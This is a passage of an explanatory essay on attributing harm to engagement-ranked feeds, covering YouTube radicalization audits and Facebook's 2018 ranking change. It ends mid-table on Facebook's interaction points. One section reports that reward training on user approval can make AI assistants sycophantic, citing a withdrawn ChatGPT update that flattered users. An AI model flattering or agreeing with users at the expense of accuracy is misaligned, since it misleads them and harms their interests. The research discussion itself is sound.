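# Attributing harm to engagement optimization: what the recommender-system disputes teach about AI assistants

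## The claim that engagement ranking causes harm, and what would show it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or accounts a person sees on an online platform. Social networks began by listing posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Most large ones now rank by predicted engagement, a practice researchers call engagement optimization. The software estimates how likely each user is to click, like, comment on, share or keep watching each item, and puts the items with the highest predicted engagement at the top. Instagram and Twitter switched to this kind of ranking in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024).

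Critics argue that ranking feeds by engagement causes harm. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these measure the attention they sell to advertisers. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research showing that sensational, moralizing and hostile posts draw more engagement. Critics therefore expect feeds ranked this way to show more of these posts and to leave users angrier at political opponents, more extreme or less happy. Platform companies reply that users' own choices explain most of what they see, and a fair number of researchers agree.

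### How a feed is ranked

Dean Eckles, an MIT researcher who had worked at Facebook and was then consulting for Twitter, laid out the standard method for a US Senate subcommittee in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking* (2021). The platform gathers candidate items. For each one, a statistical model that has learned from past behaviour predicts the probability that this user will take each of several actions. The platform multiplies every probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the items by the total:

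score = w_like × P(like) + w_comment × P(comment) + … + w_hide × P(hide)

Here P(like) is the predicted probability of a like, and w_like is the weight the company gives to likes. Unwelcome actions, such as hiding a post, have negative weights. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by Meta engineers, gives the same structure for Instagram. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that LinkedIn's feed combines predictions of long reading time with predictions of likes, comments and shares. Working systems then make further adjustments, for instance to stop one person's posts from filling the screen.

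The weighted sum is the core of the ranking objective, the quantity the recommender maximizes, which differs from what the company wants. Managers sometimes choose the weights by judgement, but they often run randomized tests to see how different weights affect broader measures, such as how many days people log in, how they answer surveys or how much revenue they bring in. Eckles told the senators that established platforms typically do not aim simply to maximize short-run engagement. Someone who learns the weights may therefore still not know what the company was trying to achieve when it chose them.

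A small example shows how much the weights matter. Post A is pleasant and post B is provocative.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a like counts 1 and a comment 15 | Score if both count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

B ranks higher than A with the heavy comment weight, but lower with equal weights. The order switches at a comment weight of 3.75, so even someone who knew all four probabilities could infer from B's higher rank only that the comment weight was above that.

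With both weights kept at 1, B outranks A for any user whose chance of commenting on B exceeds 0.16, because B's score is 0.05 plus that chance and A's score is 0.21. Someone who sees only the feed cannot tell whether B ranks first because of a heavy weight or because the user is likely to comment.

Companies run into a version of this confusion inside their own systems. Chen and colleagues found that Instagram's prediction of a like had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's past rate of liking things. Much of the prediction reflected the viewer's habit rather than the post. The like term therefore counts for more in every score for someone who likes things often, even though nobody has changed its weight.

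### The chain from objective to harm

To fully attribute a harm to engagement ranking, a researcher has to show that the ranking objective changed the order of items, that the order changed what people saw, that what they saw changed their beliefs or wellbeing, and that this change led to the harm. Suppose a platform gives comments more weight in its ranking. Quarrelsome posts may rise, unless they were already at the top. Users may see more of them, unless they scroll past or close the app. Those who do may grow colder towards the other party, which widens the gap political scientists call affective polarization, or their feelings may not change. Colder feelings may or may not lead to violence or worse government.

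Most studies test one or two of these links. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which hundreds of recruited participants used a small news site built for the study. Participants clicked on an article from a ranked list and could then highlight it, and each choice altered the ranking for later visitors. In the first version of the site, clicks alone determined the order and everybody saw the same list. In the second, highlights earned a large bonus, and left, centre and right readers each had a separate ranking. Readers of the second version clicked on more extreme articles, and left and right drifted further apart in what they read.

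That is good evidence for the early part of the chain, with two gaps. The human experiment changed the engagement bonus and the personalization together, and only simulations tested them separately. The experiment also measured clicks, not opinions. This matters because large trials on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election substantially changed what people saw but had very little effect on their short-run attitudes.

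What people see also changes whom they follow and what they click, and those choices feed the next round of predictions. For this reason, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) rejects the choice between blaming users and blaming the algorithm. In the worked example, Post B would lose if either the weight of 15 or the user's 0.05 chance of commenting fell to the level of an ordinary post. So the defence that users chose what they saw is weaker than it sounds. The useful question is how much less harm there would have been with the same users and a different objective.

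An ordinary randomized trial cannot show whether engagement ranking causes some kinds of harm. The trial compares users who get a new ranking with users who don't, and assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. But as Narayanan points out, if a ranking damages an election, it affects both groups, so comparing them would not reveal the damage.

### Product, algorithm or objective

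In public debate, people tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the product is to blame, because the harm would not have happened without the platform. The second is that the algorithm is to blame, because the platform would have done less harm if it had not ranked posts by prediction. The third and narrowest is that the engagement objective is to blame, because the same ranking system would have done less harm with a different objective.

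Evidence for the broad claim does not support the narrow one. Eckles told the Senate that viral rumours on WhatsApp set off lynchings in India, and that WhatsApp has no algorithmic ranking. Those deaths may be evidence that letting anyone forward anything to large groups causes harm, but they cannot be evidence that engagement weights do, because WhatsApp had none.

Trials of chronological feeds have a related weakness. Switching users to a newest-first feed removes the engagement weights, but also every other benefit of ranking, including much of the defence against spam. If users are no better off after the switch, engagement optimization may still be harmful, because a feed ranked for some other goal might be better than both. To test the objective, researchers have to change it and keep the rest of the system the same. Smitha Milli and colleagues came close to doing this in the Knight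 First Amendment Institute's *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which compares Twitter's engagement ranking with a ranking by what users said they wanted to see. Ranking by stated preference reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, though it may also have reinforced echo chambers.

"The algorithm" is hard to define, which makes it hard to blame for harm. In *The Myth of the Algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich point out that account suggestions, search, moderation models and hand-written business rules also decide what a user sees. They conclude that the algorithm is in effect the entire system.

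### Rival causes

Companies most often cite user demand as the rival explanation. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, describes conflicting evidence. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations reach increasingly partisan or conspiratorial material, but the records of real users suggest that people mostly reach such material by other routes, such as links from other websites. A recommender can therefore lean towards extreme content and still account for little of that content's audience.

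The supply of posts also matters, since a feed can only rank what people have posted. If one party's politicians write for outrage and another's do not, their reach will differ under almost any ranking. But the effects of supply are hard to separate from those of ranking, because creators see what does well and adapt, so the ranking weights partly shape what they post. The platform also influences whom users follow, since people often choose accounts from its list of suggestions.

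Moderation rules can have large effects that look like the effects of ranking. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network, then lowered the chance that each user would see it. A 10% reduction barely changed the post's reach, but a 20% reduction cut it tenfold. An outsider who saw some kind of post nearly vanish might well suspect a major change in the algorithm when the cause was a mild penalty.

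Interface features such as endless scrolling, notifications and the reshare button work under any ranking. Neither Facebook nor Twitter originally let users reshare posts from their feeds, and adding that feature made long chains of sharing possible.

Finally, a platform's owner can deliberately favor some users in the feed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced how X, formerly Twitter, treated people who paid for its blue checkmark. The 2023 code multiplied their posts' scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. Those multipliers no longer operate in the 2025 release, but the checkmark is still an input to the ranking model, and outsiders cannot see its effect. Boosting paying customers is a business decision, so any harm it causes is not evidence about engagement optimization.

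### Amplified compared with what?

Many of these disputes depend on what "amplification" means. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, found that people use it to mean greater reach than another design would give, reach of any kind, or showing users content they never asked to see. Only the first sense supports a causal claim. In that sense, amplification is how much people see an item under a given ranking divided by how much they would see it under a baseline, the alternative that the researcher picks for comparison.

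The usual baseline is a chronological feed, which is not fully neutral because it favours accounts that post often. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new upload would be useless, so no natural baseline exists. People also change their behaviour when their feed changes. Eckles gives the example of a relative who posts constantly about politics you dislike. An engagement ranking hides most of those posts and shows you the family news. A chronological feed shows you everything, so you eventually unfollow the relative and then see less opposing opinion than the engagement ranking would have shown you.

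Past rankings also distort the chronological feed used as a baseline. Lum and Lazovich simulated 100 accounts with identical interests and a ranking that secretly favoured a few of them. In each round, users followed some of the accounts they saw. After 50 rounds, the researchers measured amplification against a chronological feed. When the favouritism had been constant, they measured no amplification, because the favoured accounts had already gained enough followers to dominate the chronological feed too. If the earlier rankings had been fair, a strong boost would have shown up as roughly four times the baseline exposure. A finding of no amplification may therefore mean that the ranking has been biased for years.

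### Which method tests which link

No single method covers the whole chain, so an attribution has to join findings from different methods, often from different platforms and years.

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers set up automated accounts, script their behaviour and record what the platform recommends. This tests what the ranking offers in response to a given pattern of behaviour, but it does not measure any effect on people's beliefs. The results also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits, which took roughly nine person-months, and found that TikTok had changed significantly in three years.

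Audits that use scripted accounts usually can't show whether the platform responded to an account's profile or its behaviour, because a "young" and an "old" account tend to differ in both. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X. A language model chose each account's actions according to one of 14 fixed personas. Among accounts with the same persona, they varied only the age, gender or location that X could see. Averaged over all personas, these details made little difference to the feed, but they had larger effects for some personas, and the direction of the effect varied by persona.

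In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023), four bots watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One bot then continued along that person's actual path, while the other three picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. Comparing the paths separates what the person sought out from what the recommender supplied. The study does not compare engagement weights with any other weights.

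Data donation, in which users give researchers their own platform records, shows what real people saw and clicked. Researchers can link the records to surveys, but they still can't observe what the same person would have seen and done without the recommender.

Company trials make that comparison by randomly assigning users to different rankings, or by keeping some users, called a holdback group, on an older system. Trials that include surveys can also measure attitudes. Twitter kept a holdback group on a chronological feed from 2016. Its members saw about 38% fewer posts a day, so raw counts of harmful posts would have made the chronological feed look better even if harmful posts made up the same share of both feeds. Companies also decide which trials to run and which to publish.

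Browser extensions let researchers run trials without the platforms' permission by reordering the feed on the user's computer. Stray and colleagues did this for six months with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. The gap between how warmly participants felt toward their own party and toward the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Such trials test the links from ranking to belief, but they leave out phone apps, and creators have no reason to change what they post because only the participants' feeds are reordered.

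The objective is the hardest part to see from outside. Audits in which researchers read a platform's published code could help, but they are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one inspected source code, and that one did not concern a recommender. Their own audit of X found 30 ranking weights in the code, all with a default of zero because X sets the real values elsewhere. The code therefore shows which actions X predicts but not which ones it rewards. Leaked documents and legal discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over internal files, sometimes fill that gap. Both can reveal what a company chose and what its staff believed about the results, though staff can also be wrong about causes.

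### The same question for AI assistants

Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT with a reward signal, a score that makes some responses more likely and others less likely. Part of that score can come from users' approval, such as thumbs-up ratings. If people approve of flattery, this training may produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. *Dead Cognitions* (2026) cites theorems that give conditions under which optimizing a reward systematically favours agreement over correctness, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) adds that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. But the flattery might have other causes, and most outsiders see only the assistant's answers. In *User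 Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users blame the training, some blame a deliberate business decision and some blame users themselves.

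## YouTube recommendations and radicalization

The best-known accusation against engagement ranking is that YouTube's recommendations turn ordinary viewers into extremists. Researchers have tested this claim with comment records, automated accounts, browsing panels and experiments, and for several years their results seemed to contradict one another.

### The accusation and YouTube's response

In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube kept recommending more and more extreme videos. She reported that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white-supremacist rants, Hillary Clinton videos led to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. A Wall Street Journal feature that year reported a similar pattern. Later in 2018 a Daily Beast headline called YouTube's algorithm a "far-right radicalization factory",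 as Reason (2022) recounts.

The evidence was thin. Tufekci cited Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who wrote a program to collect the non-personalized recommendations that followed searches for "Trump" or "Clinton". According to Noahpinion's *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic*, the recommendations tended to favour whichever candidate the program had searched for. This bias doesn't show that recommendations grew more extreme or that anybody's views changed.

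*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions of the charge. In a filter bubble, YouTube recommends videos that match the viewer's existing leanings. In a rabbit hole, which is what Tufekci described, the videos match those leanings and become more extreme over time.

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less harmful misinformation and less "borderline content", meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. The company later said that this had cut watch time for such material by 50 to 70%. Paul, in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, describes the 50% figure as a fall in watch time that came through recommendations, and notes that little public evidence supports it. If the figure is right, much of this material's audience had been coming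 from recommendations. The figure doesn't show how much total viewing fell, because people could still reach the videos through subscriptions, searches or links.

Critics also often cite the figure that recommendations account for about 70% of what people watch on YouTube. But counting clicks overstates what a recommender causes. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon customer who clicks on a recommended hat while looking at winter gloves. The customer might have searched for a hat anyway.

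### Comment trails and logged-out audits

Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, ran the first large quantitative test. Outsiders can't see who watches a video, so the researchers used comments as a stand-in, collecting more than 72 million on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They sorted the political channels into three groups: the "Intellectual Dark Web" of podcasters and academics such as Joe Rogan and Jordan Peterson; the "alt-lite", who entertain white-nationalist ideas but reject the label; and the openly white-supremacist alt-right. Large media channels served as a comparison.

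The researchers took people who had commented only on the two milder groups of channels and checked whether they later commented on alt-right videos. Of those who fit this description in 2017 and could still be tracked in 2018, about 12% had gone on to comment on alt-right videos, compared with under 4% of people who started on the media channels. About 40% of all alt-right commenters in 2018 had at some earlier time commented only on the milder channels.

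The paper's appendix includes the same test in reverse, and the result weakens the idea of a one-way pipeline. Of the alt-right commenters from 2017 whom the researchers could track, about 45% commented on alt-lite videos in 2018 and 30% on Intellectual Dark Web videos. Heavy traffic towards the milder channels is unsurprising because they are much bigger, but the audiences were still mixing in both directions.

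Ribeiro and colleagues gathered more than 2 million YouTube recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated viewers who followed five in a row. About one in 25 simulated viewers who started from an alt-lite channel and followed channel recommendations came across an alt-right channel. Among those who followed video recommendations, about one in 2,000 did. The researchers called the trails of users' comments strong evidence of radicalization but said this evidence gave little insight into its causes.

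At the end of 2019, Ledwich and Zaitsev's *Algorithmic Extremism* came down much more confidently in YouTube's favour, concluding that the algorithm actively discourages people from visiting extremist content. Ledwich and Zaitsev labelled 816 political channels and estimated how many recommendations ran between each kind. The net flow went from fringe channels to mainstream ones. For example, an estimated 5.5 million more recommendations led from conspiracy channels to partisan right-wing channels, a group dominated by Fox News, than the other way.

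Ledwich and Zaitsev's software, however, collected recommendations as an anonymous visitor with no watch history. Sancho McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, replied that the finding therefore applies only to new users, and pointed out that YouTube's engineers list watch history among the system's inputs. Ledwich and Zaitsev had argued that YouTube was unlikely to treat logged-in users very differently, but they also wrote that they had seen recommendations become more specific with each video watched.

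McCann's objection is right, and it applies equally to the simulated walks of Ribeiro and colleagues. Both audits measured YouTube's recommendations without personalization, but the accusation was about personalized recommendations. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* found that most of the studies it covered had ignored personalization. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* did include it, and found that YouTube promoted extreme material to accounts that had viewed far-right content, whereas Reddit and Gab did not.

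### Panels of real viewers

Browsing panels avoid this problem by following real people. In 2021 a team led by Homa Hosseinmardi published an analysis of the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. On average, people's consumption of radical videos did not rise over months or within a session. It closely matched what the same people read elsewhere on the web, and many views began with a link on another site. People who watched two to four highly partisan videos in quick succession went on to watch more of them, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the viewers or the recommendations had changed, because their data recorded the pages people visited and not the recommendations they saw.

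*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), by Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, filled that gap with a browser extension that also captured recommendations. The study followed 1,181 people in 2020. Only 6% watched any extremist videos, and most of those who did had subscribed to extremist channels, according to Thought Shrapnel's *An end to rabbit hole radicalization?* (2023). Viewers of these channels also tended to score high on measures of racial resentment and hostile sexism. The researchers precisely defined a rabbit hole, looked for cases in the data, and concluded that people reached extremist channels mainly by seeking them out.

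This is good evidence against the idea that sidebar recommendations converted viewers en masse, but weaker evidence about how the 6% started watching, since subscribers may have first found the channels through recommendations years before the study began. In the data, YouTube also recommended more of the same when resentful people watched these channels. The researchers warned that even slight amplification could do damage across an audience of YouTube's size.

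### A hundred thousand scripted viewers

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran the largest sock-puppet audit, reported in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). They argued that earlier audits had probably understated the problem because they used accounts with no watch history. Each of the 100,000 puppets watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions, from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded each puppet's homepage and had it follow "up next" recommendations for 20 steps.

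They scored each video from the Twitter accounts of people who had shared it:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

Here R and L are the numbers of well-known right-wing and left-wing figures those people followed. The score ranges from −1 (furthest left) to +1 (furthest right).

The homepages showed a clear filter bubble. The first video was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very-right puppets and very left-wing for 58% of the very-left ones. There was little sign of a rabbit hole, since recommendations became only slightly more extreme over 20 steps. Their average slant went from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right puppets and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones.

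Haroon and colleagues found more cause for concern in recommendations to channels that earlier researchers had listed as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. These made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of the puppets encountered at least one. The 36% figure does not by itself show escalation, because a constant 2% chance at each of 20 steps would give a third of puppets at least one such encounter. The list was also broad. It included the Intellectual Dark Web, in which Ribeiro and colleagues had placed Joe Rogan, and religious conservatives, for whom Ledwich and Zaitsev's examples were Ben Shapiro and PragerU. So a puppet could count as having encountered problematic content without seeing anything close to white supremacism.

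Horta Ribeiro raised a different objection in Tech Policy Press' *New study suggests rightwing bias in YouTube recommendation algorithm*: the puppets did not have real people's histories, and real people don't follow recommendations blindly. Haroon and colleagues acknowledged both points. Their audit shows what would happen if partisans followed YouTube's recommendations.

Audits disagree even on that narrower question. Haroon and colleagues found a right-wing bias, partly because puppets trained on an equal mix of left and right videos got mostly right-wing homepages. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots on new accounts and found a left-leaning bias. In a 2022 study by Megan Brown and colleagues, real people logged into their own accounts and clicked through 20 sets of recommendations by a fixed rule, and the recommendations drifted mildly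 to the centre-right whatever the user's politics. The results seem to depend a good deal on which videos the audits start from and how they score them.

### Copying a real viewer's history

A sock-puppet account that ends up watching partisan videos proves little unless we know what a similar person would have watched without the recommendations. The counterfactual-bot experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues provides such a comparison.

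1. The researchers take a run of 120 videos that a real person watched, from a panel recorded between October 2021 and December 2022.
2. Four bots log into separate accounts and watch the first 60 videos, with shortened viewing times and pauses in proportion to the person's own. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
3. One bot, the control, goes on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The second always takes the top video in the sidebar. The third picks at random from the top 30 sidebar videos, and the fourth from the top 15 on the homepage.
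4. The researchers score each video by the political leaning of its channel and subtract:

preference = control bot's score − rule-following bot's score

Higher scores are further right. For a far-right viewer, a positive gap means the person watched more partisan videos than the recommender alone would have served. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute this gap to the person's own preference.

They did this for 125 people. Only about 1% of the panel sample had far-right histories, so the researchers deliberately chose 93 people who had them and added 32 centrists for comparison. With repeats, they obtained 1,304 bot trajectories.

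The gap was small for centrists but positive for far-right viewers, and it grew with the number of far-right videos in their history. The baseline estimates were 0.016 for random sidebar picks, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where one standard deviation across videos is 0.08. The gap did not change as the bots went deeper into the recommendations. After a burst of far-right viewing, real users watched more partisan material than the bots did, which suggests that the bursts in the 2021 panel reflected a change in what people wanted. Results were similar for far-left viewers.

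Horta Ribeiro, who worked on both the 2019 comment study and this one, concluded in a thread that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than they do now. Brown (2024) quotes the thread in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*.

The second experiment measured how long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to videos from a centrist's. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos of the switch. The homepage's average slant also settled after about 30 videos, but a few far-right recommendations still appeared there after 90. When bots had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, far-right recommendations took longer to disappear from the homepage, but not from the sidebar.

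So a viewer who loses interest in far-right videos can get away from them fairly quickly. But because the bots were scripted to change what they watched, the experiment can't show whether the recommendations make a real person less likely to want to watch something else.

### Does a history reveal a taste?

The method treats what a person watched as evidence of what that person independently wanted. This is its weakest point, because the person had already been using YouTube, and its recommendations may have influenced what they watched.

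Suppose a viewer's original taste would have led to videos with an average score of 0.05, but years of recommendations push the average up to 0.20. Today's recommender, on its own, would supply videos averaging 0.15. The method would then show a preference gap of 0.05 and a moderating effect from the recommender, even though recommendations caused the entire rise. Lum and Lazovich's simulation of chronological feeds had the same problem, because past favouritism was already part of the baseline.

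Copying the first 60 videos gives the four bots the same viewing history, which is necessary for a fair comparison of what comes next, but it cannot show whether a taste was original or acquired.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues fault earlier studies for not showing what people would have watched without recommendations, but their control bot doesn't show this either, because it retraces the path of someone who had a sidebar and a homepage full of suggestions. The experiment compares a person using the recommender with the recommender running alone, and doesn't include a person without the recommender.

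A list of 30 recommended videos can be moderate on average and still contain the one video that a far-right viewer is looking for. The viewer will pick that video, but a bot choosing at random will usually miss it. An experiment that uses such bots would then make the recommender look moderating, even though it helped the viewer find the video.

Evidence from outside the experiment also supports the preference explanation. People who watch far-right videos also tend to visit far-right websites, where YouTube's recommender does not choose what they see. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also cite research on the shutdown of Parler, a right-wing social network, which had little effect on total consumption of conspiratorial content because users found it elsewhere. Demand probably explains most far-right viewing in this period. But the bot experiment alone shows only that, in early 2023, passively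 accepting YouTube's suggestions led to a more moderate diet than heavy partisans chose for themselves. Even that finding relies on desktop histories and on compressing months of viewing into two or three days.

### Why bots and panels disagreed

Much of the apparent contradiction disappears once the studies are lined up by who was choosing the videos.

| Study | Watch history | Who chose the next video | Question it can answer |
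|---|---|---|---|
| Ledwich and Zaitsev | None | Nobody; software counted the options | What does YouTube offer a stranger? |
| Haroon and colleagues | 100 videos of one political slant | A script | What does it offer a partisan who always accepts? |
| Chen, Nyhan and colleagues | The person's own | The person | What do people watch, and how do they get there? |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Copied from a person | A script, compared with the person | Does accepting recommendations lead to more partisan viewing than the person's own choices? |

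A third of puppets can come across a problematic channel while only 6% of people watch extremist videos, because most people ignore most recommendations. Recommendations can also favor a partisan's existing views, as Haroon and colleagues found, but less strongly than the partisan does. Critics cite the puppets as evidence of what YouTube makes available, and defenders cite the panels as evidence of what people take up, but neither shows how much harm results.

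### From watching to believing

All of these studies measured only what people watched. Liu and colleagues also measured opinions. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each subsequent video from four recommendations. For some participants, two of the four agreed with the video they had just seen, and for the rest, three did. Participants watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average, and answered questions about the policy roughly a week before watching and again immediately afterwards.

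The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos fell by 12 percentage points, about as much as if they had picked at random from the list. Opinions hardly changed, and in most groups the researchers detected no effect. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and some moderates by 0.05 towards the conservative side on a scale from 0 to 1. The first three experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so the researchers were unlikely to miss a substantial short-term shift.

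A fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole hypothesis directly. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally partisan or became more extreme. The escalation had no detectable effect on their opinions.

These experiments fill a gap in the evidence, but they do not directly test the original accusation. The recommendations were not personalized, and one session cannot show the effects of years of viewing. For ethical reasons, the researchers also avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, which were among critics' greatest concerns. A sample of this kind also could not detect a large effect on a very small number of susceptible people, because the average opinion would not noticeably change if one viewer in 10,000 became violent.

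Liu and colleagues also describe a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but again had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Together, the experiments make it hard to believe that modest changes in recommendations quickly polarize most viewers on familiar issues.

### Supply and demand

In a paper first circulated in 2019, the political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips argued that YouTube's far-right audience had already become radicalized for reasons outside YouTube, and that creators made videos to meet the demand. In their account, YouTube gave creators a way to reach this audience and earn money from it. Munger and Phillips rejected what they called the "zombie bite" picture, in which exposure to a radical video infects the viewer.

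This explanation fits much of the evidence. It explains why extremist viewers subscribe to channels and arrive from other websites. It also fits the history of the channels that Ribeiro and colleagues studied. Four of the five biggest alt-right channels already existed by 2013, but alt-right channels published relatively little until 2016. One of the five, The Golden One, first posted mostly about working out and video games and turned to politics later. The sequence looks more like creators responding to a growing market than like an algorithm leading viewers to propaganda that already existed.

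But recommendations can influence both supply and demand, since creators adapt to what gets views and a recommendation can turn a vague grievance into demand for a particular channel. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) similarly treats extremism as a product of both what people watch and what platforms give creators an incentive to produce. Munger and Phillips' account is therefore a strong objection to the idea that YouTube radicalizes passive viewers, but it counts less against the idea that YouTube's design made radical politics more profitable.

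None of the experiments could detect that second effect. A bot that follows recommendations for 60 videos and a participant on a copy of YouTube both see only what creators have already made.

### Recent audits

Audits from 2025 and 2026 have mostly extended older methods to new places and formats. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) describes a study of YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos, which found that recommendations tend to shift from politics to ordinary entertainment. This agrees with the results from the counterfactual bots, though people swipe through Shorts and rarely choose from a list.

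*Empire Amplifier* (2026) tests whether YouTube prioritizes colonial content, using automated accounts on computers in Kyrgyzstan with Kyrgyz as the preferred language. The researchers collected search results, autoplay videos, and sidebar and homepage recommendations, and used each account only once so that no history carried over. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examines the French presidential campaign of 2022. Its bots opened YouTube's national news section in a clean browser and let autoplay choose the next four videos. The bots had no watch history, so McCann's 2019 objection applies to them too.

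The panel researchers took the match between people's reading on other websites and their viewing on YouTube as a sign of preferences independent of the recommender. If YouTube's recommender uses that reading, the match could come partly from the recommender. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) sets out a test of whether visiting news articles on other websites changes a person's YouTube homepage.

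### The system before 2019

The press accusations concerned the recommender of 2018 and earlier. Ribeiro and colleagues collected their recommendations in mid-2019, months after YouTube announced the change, and the later audits and bot experiments came after that. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say their findings apply only to the period after 2019, because testing the older system would mean recreating YouTube as it was then. A finding that today's recommendations are moderate could mean either that they were never very radicalizing or that they were and YouTube fixed them.

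Some records from the earlier period exist. The 2021 panel covers 2016 to 2019 and shows no general climb towards extreme videos, which is evidence against the strongest claims of mass radicalization. The comment trails go back further and show people moving to the alt-right. But neither includes the personalized recommendations people saw at the time, so neither can separate the recommender's influence from viewers' own choices. Liu and colleagues tried to get around this by making their recommendations more slanted than YouTube's current ones. Their experiment tests how people respond to a slanted list, but it can't show what the 2018 system recommended or to whom.

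YouTube's claim of a 50 to 70% fall presumably rests on internal measurements. Publishing them would show how much borderline viewing the old recommendations had produced, but might not settle whether the engagement objective was to blame. YouTube changed how it recommended one class of videos, which it could do while still ranking everything else by predicted engagement and satisfaction. No published study has compared two versions of YouTube that differ only in what they maximize.

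## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the leaked documents

Facebook has tested different versions of its ranking objective on its users, and a leak made some of these tests public. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager on the company's civic integrity team, gave the Wall Street Journal, US regulators and Congress a large set of internal files, now known as the Facebook Papers. The files describe what Facebook designed its News Feed to maximize from January 2018, what staff thought of the results, and tests in which the company removed or reduced parts of the formula.

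### Why Facebook changed the ranking

Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). The feed would favour posts likely to start conversations among friends and show fewer posts from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research finding that passively consuming media was worse for wellbeing than interacting with other people, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. A month earlier, in *Hard Questions* (2017), the company had said it would accept a short-term loss on some engagement measures to reduce passive consumption.

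In internal memos, staff gave a second reason for the ranking change. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported that likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Facebook feared that users would eventually leave. Its data scientists never worked out the cause, though they suspected that the amount of video and other professional content contributed.

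Facebook already ranked by engagement before 2018. The 2018 change gave less weight to time spent and more to interactions between people. Comparing the feed before and after the change therefore compares two engagement objectives, and can't show what would have happened if the feed hadn't been ranked by engagement.

### How the points worked

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that staff had little more than a month to decide how many points each kind of interaction should earn. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more posts people wrote as a result. The points therefore reflected both what users valued and what kept them posting.

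| Interaction | Points, first half of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
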